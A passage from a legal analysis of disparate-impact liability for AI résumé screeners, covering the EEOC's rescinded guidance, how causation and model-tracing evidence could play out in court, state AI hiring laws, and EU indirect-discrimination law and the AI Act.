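2. The claimant must prove that the challenged practice itself caused the disparity, as opposed to outside factors or the employer's other practices.
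3. The claimant must identify an alternative that causes less disparity and serves the employer equally well, including on cost.

Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises a rebuttal published on July 1 by former EEOC leaders, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, wording that doesn't require intent. They criticise the opinion for relying on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined, and for offering no evidence that employers respond to the law with race-based decisions. They also call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" on automated decision systems, and warn that the opinion would let employers use AI tools without checking them against the requirements of the job.

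The critics have the better reading of current law. *Griggs* did not require intent, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that *Griggs* involved at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination. Its view may fare better in future cases, because in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination, and it could treat Title VII the same way.

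For now, the opinion doesn't change the statute or bind the courts, and applicants can still sue, as Husch Blackwell stresses. State agencies can also enforce their own laws. The opinion covers only Title VII, while the collective action against Workday is under the age discrimination law. The constitutional argument is weaker for age, because the Constitution restricts government decisions based on age much less than those based on race.

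The EEOC is also trying to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. Constangy's *The Big Ten* lists a final rule to rescind them among the agency's planned actions, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review. Ogletree points out that an agenda of planned actions states what an agency intends and does not change the law. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has already removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations.

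On June 24, two weeks after the Justice Department called the guidelines unconstitutional, the White House's regulatory office renewed their record-keeping requirements until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026). The EEOC plans to rescind those requirements as well. That would matter for audits, because calculating an impact ratio requires records of who applied and who advanced.

In lending, the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act stopped recognising disparate-impact claims on July 21, 2026, when a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule took effect. A borrower could still challenge a mortgage-scoring model under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Act covers disparate impact. Courts also no longer have to accept an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute, so a judge could read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act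 differently from the bureau.

### Can an inherited bias meet the causation requirement?

The Office of Legal Counsel notes in its opinion that Congress kept the existing causation requirement in 1991. The Office wants courts to apply it strictly from the first complaint onwards, partly to protect businesses from lawsuits over "racial disparities they did not create".

Web text about women's colleges has no effect on an employer's applicants until the employer uses a model that responds to it. If the employer argues that it isn't responsible for a bias from pretraining because other people wrote the text, it confuses the origin of the association with the cause of the rejections.

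Differences between the applicants are a better example of an outside factor. Suppose a screener advances 30% of white applicants and 21% of Black applicants. Matched tests and an analysis of qualifications suggest that the screener's response to names accounts for six of the nine percentage points, and differences in relevant experience account for the other three. The screener created the six-point gap, but the employer could plausibly call the other three points external or defend them as job-related. An impact ratio can't separate the two parts of the gap, so a strict causation requirement would make matched tests more useful to claimants.

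Better tracing methods could also make it harder for claimants to satisfy the rule that they identify a particular practice. Courts can make an exception when the elements of a process cannot be separated, but an employer could argue that the claimant should have separated the model's scores from the cut-off and the recruiters' choices. Requiring claimants to separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning would be hard to justify, because the employer applies a single finished model to each applicant.

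The opinion's focus on likely intent is a bigger threat to claims about inherited bias. An employer that unknowingly downloads a biased model has not intended to discriminate. If the law required a strong inference of intent, that employer would have a good defence, while one whose screener had learned from prejudiced managers might not. The bias's origin would then matter a great deal to liability.

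### How tracing evidence could help either side

Courts have not settled how to treat the tracing methods that researchers use, so the following is legal analysis and not established doctrine. The same result could help different parties:

| Tracing result | Use for a claimant | Use for a defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the pretrained model shrinks the gap, with no loss of performance | Shows that the screener contributed and supplies a less discriminatory alternative | The employer can adopt the new model and argue that it never refused an alternative |
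| Correcting the employer's past decisions shrinks the gap | Suggests that the employer's managers discriminated | A vendor can argue that its customer's records caused the disparity |
| Removing a race direction from the model closes the gap | Shows that the screener was using information related to race | If performance falls too, the employer can argue that the direction also carried information about skills |
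| Neither the model nor the records explain the gap | Little, although selection rates may still prove a disparity | The employer can argue that the gap reflects real differences in qualifications |

The first result would be the most useful to a claimant, even under the Justice Department's reading. The opinion accepts that refusing an equally effective alternative can support a strong inference that the employer's justification is a pretext. If an employer commissions a study, learns that another model would halve the gap without drawbacks, and keeps the old one, the claimant has evidence that comes close to proving intent. This gives cautious employers an unfortunate reason not to investigate.

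An employer that does switch models could face a discrimination claim over the switch itself. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. If the employer knew only that its impact ratio was low, it might seem to have switched for that reason. Tracing evidence that the old model scored identical résumés lower under Black names could help it argue that it switched to stop unequal treatment.

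A vendor's most valuable evidence would show that the disparity depended on the customer's data. If the same model produced a gap when trained on one employer's records and none when trained on another's, the vendor could compare itself to the maker of Lin's spreadsheet. The comparison would be imperfect, because a vendor that trains a model on a customer's past decisions does more than apply criteria the customer chose. The vendor would also need repeated runs to rule out chance, and a comparison with other pretrained models to rule out its own contribution.

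### State laws

Several states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. In California, civil rights rules in force since October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. They treat a company as an employer's agent if it performs a traditional hiring function, even when software does the work. They also require employers to keep related records for four years, and make the quality and results of anti-bias testing relevant to a claim or defence. An employer that never tested its screening software may be worse off in a Californian court, so the rules reduce the incentive to avoid testing.

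Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whether or not they intend it. The law specifically bans using postal codes as a proxy for a protected group. New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025. The agency had said in guidance earlier that year that an organisation can be liable for a discriminatory tool even if another company developed it.

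Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since October 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Mills calls this the strictest employer-liability provision in any US state, but its practical effect may be modest because employers already gain little under ordinary disparate-impact law by blaming the software.

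Colorado, by contrast, repealed its 2024 AI law, which would have required employers to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems. The state first delayed that law, then replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027 and focuses on disclosure to the people affected. Colorado's ordinary discrimination law still applies to employers that use AI.

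### The European Union

EU law calls its version of disparate impact "indirect discrimination". It occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group, such as people of a particular sex or ethnic origin, at a disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. As in the United States, a claimant doesn't have to show intent or explain where the disparity came from.

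The rules of evidence also help people who can't see inside a system. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that if employees could not understand a pay system and women earned less on average, the employer had to prove that the system was not discriminatory. In *Meister* (2012), the court held that a rejected applicant had no right to see the employer's files. But it also held that an employer's refusal to disclose anything could count against it, so a company that won't explain its screener takes a similar risk.

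The EU's AI Act classes most hiring software as high-risk and adds duties for the companies that provide it. A provider must examine its training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, then take steps to prevent them. The employer with the résumé screener would probably count as a provider, because it built the system for its own use. It could examine its ten years of hiring records but not the pretraining text behind Qwen 3, and it is unclear how far the duty extends to data that another company used at an earlier stage.

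The Act's documentation rules are meant to fill that gap. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give companies that build on their models information about each model's abilities and limits, and about the type, origin and filtering of its training data. Developers must describe their methods for detecting bias in a separate file for regulators, which those companies have no right to see. Developers of open models don't have to provide either document unless the model poses a systemic risk, though they must still publish a summary of the training content. An employer that downloads an open model may therefore have full access to its weights but less documentation than a customer of a closed model.

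Rejected applicants are also unlikely to succeed in suing the developer under the EU's new product liability rules. These rules cover software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, but they compensate for harms such as injury and property damage, not for discrimination alone.

In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties for hiring systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The delay does not change indirect discrimination law, so an employer in the EU can be liable for a disparity in its screener's decisions before the Act requires it to look for the cause in the training data.
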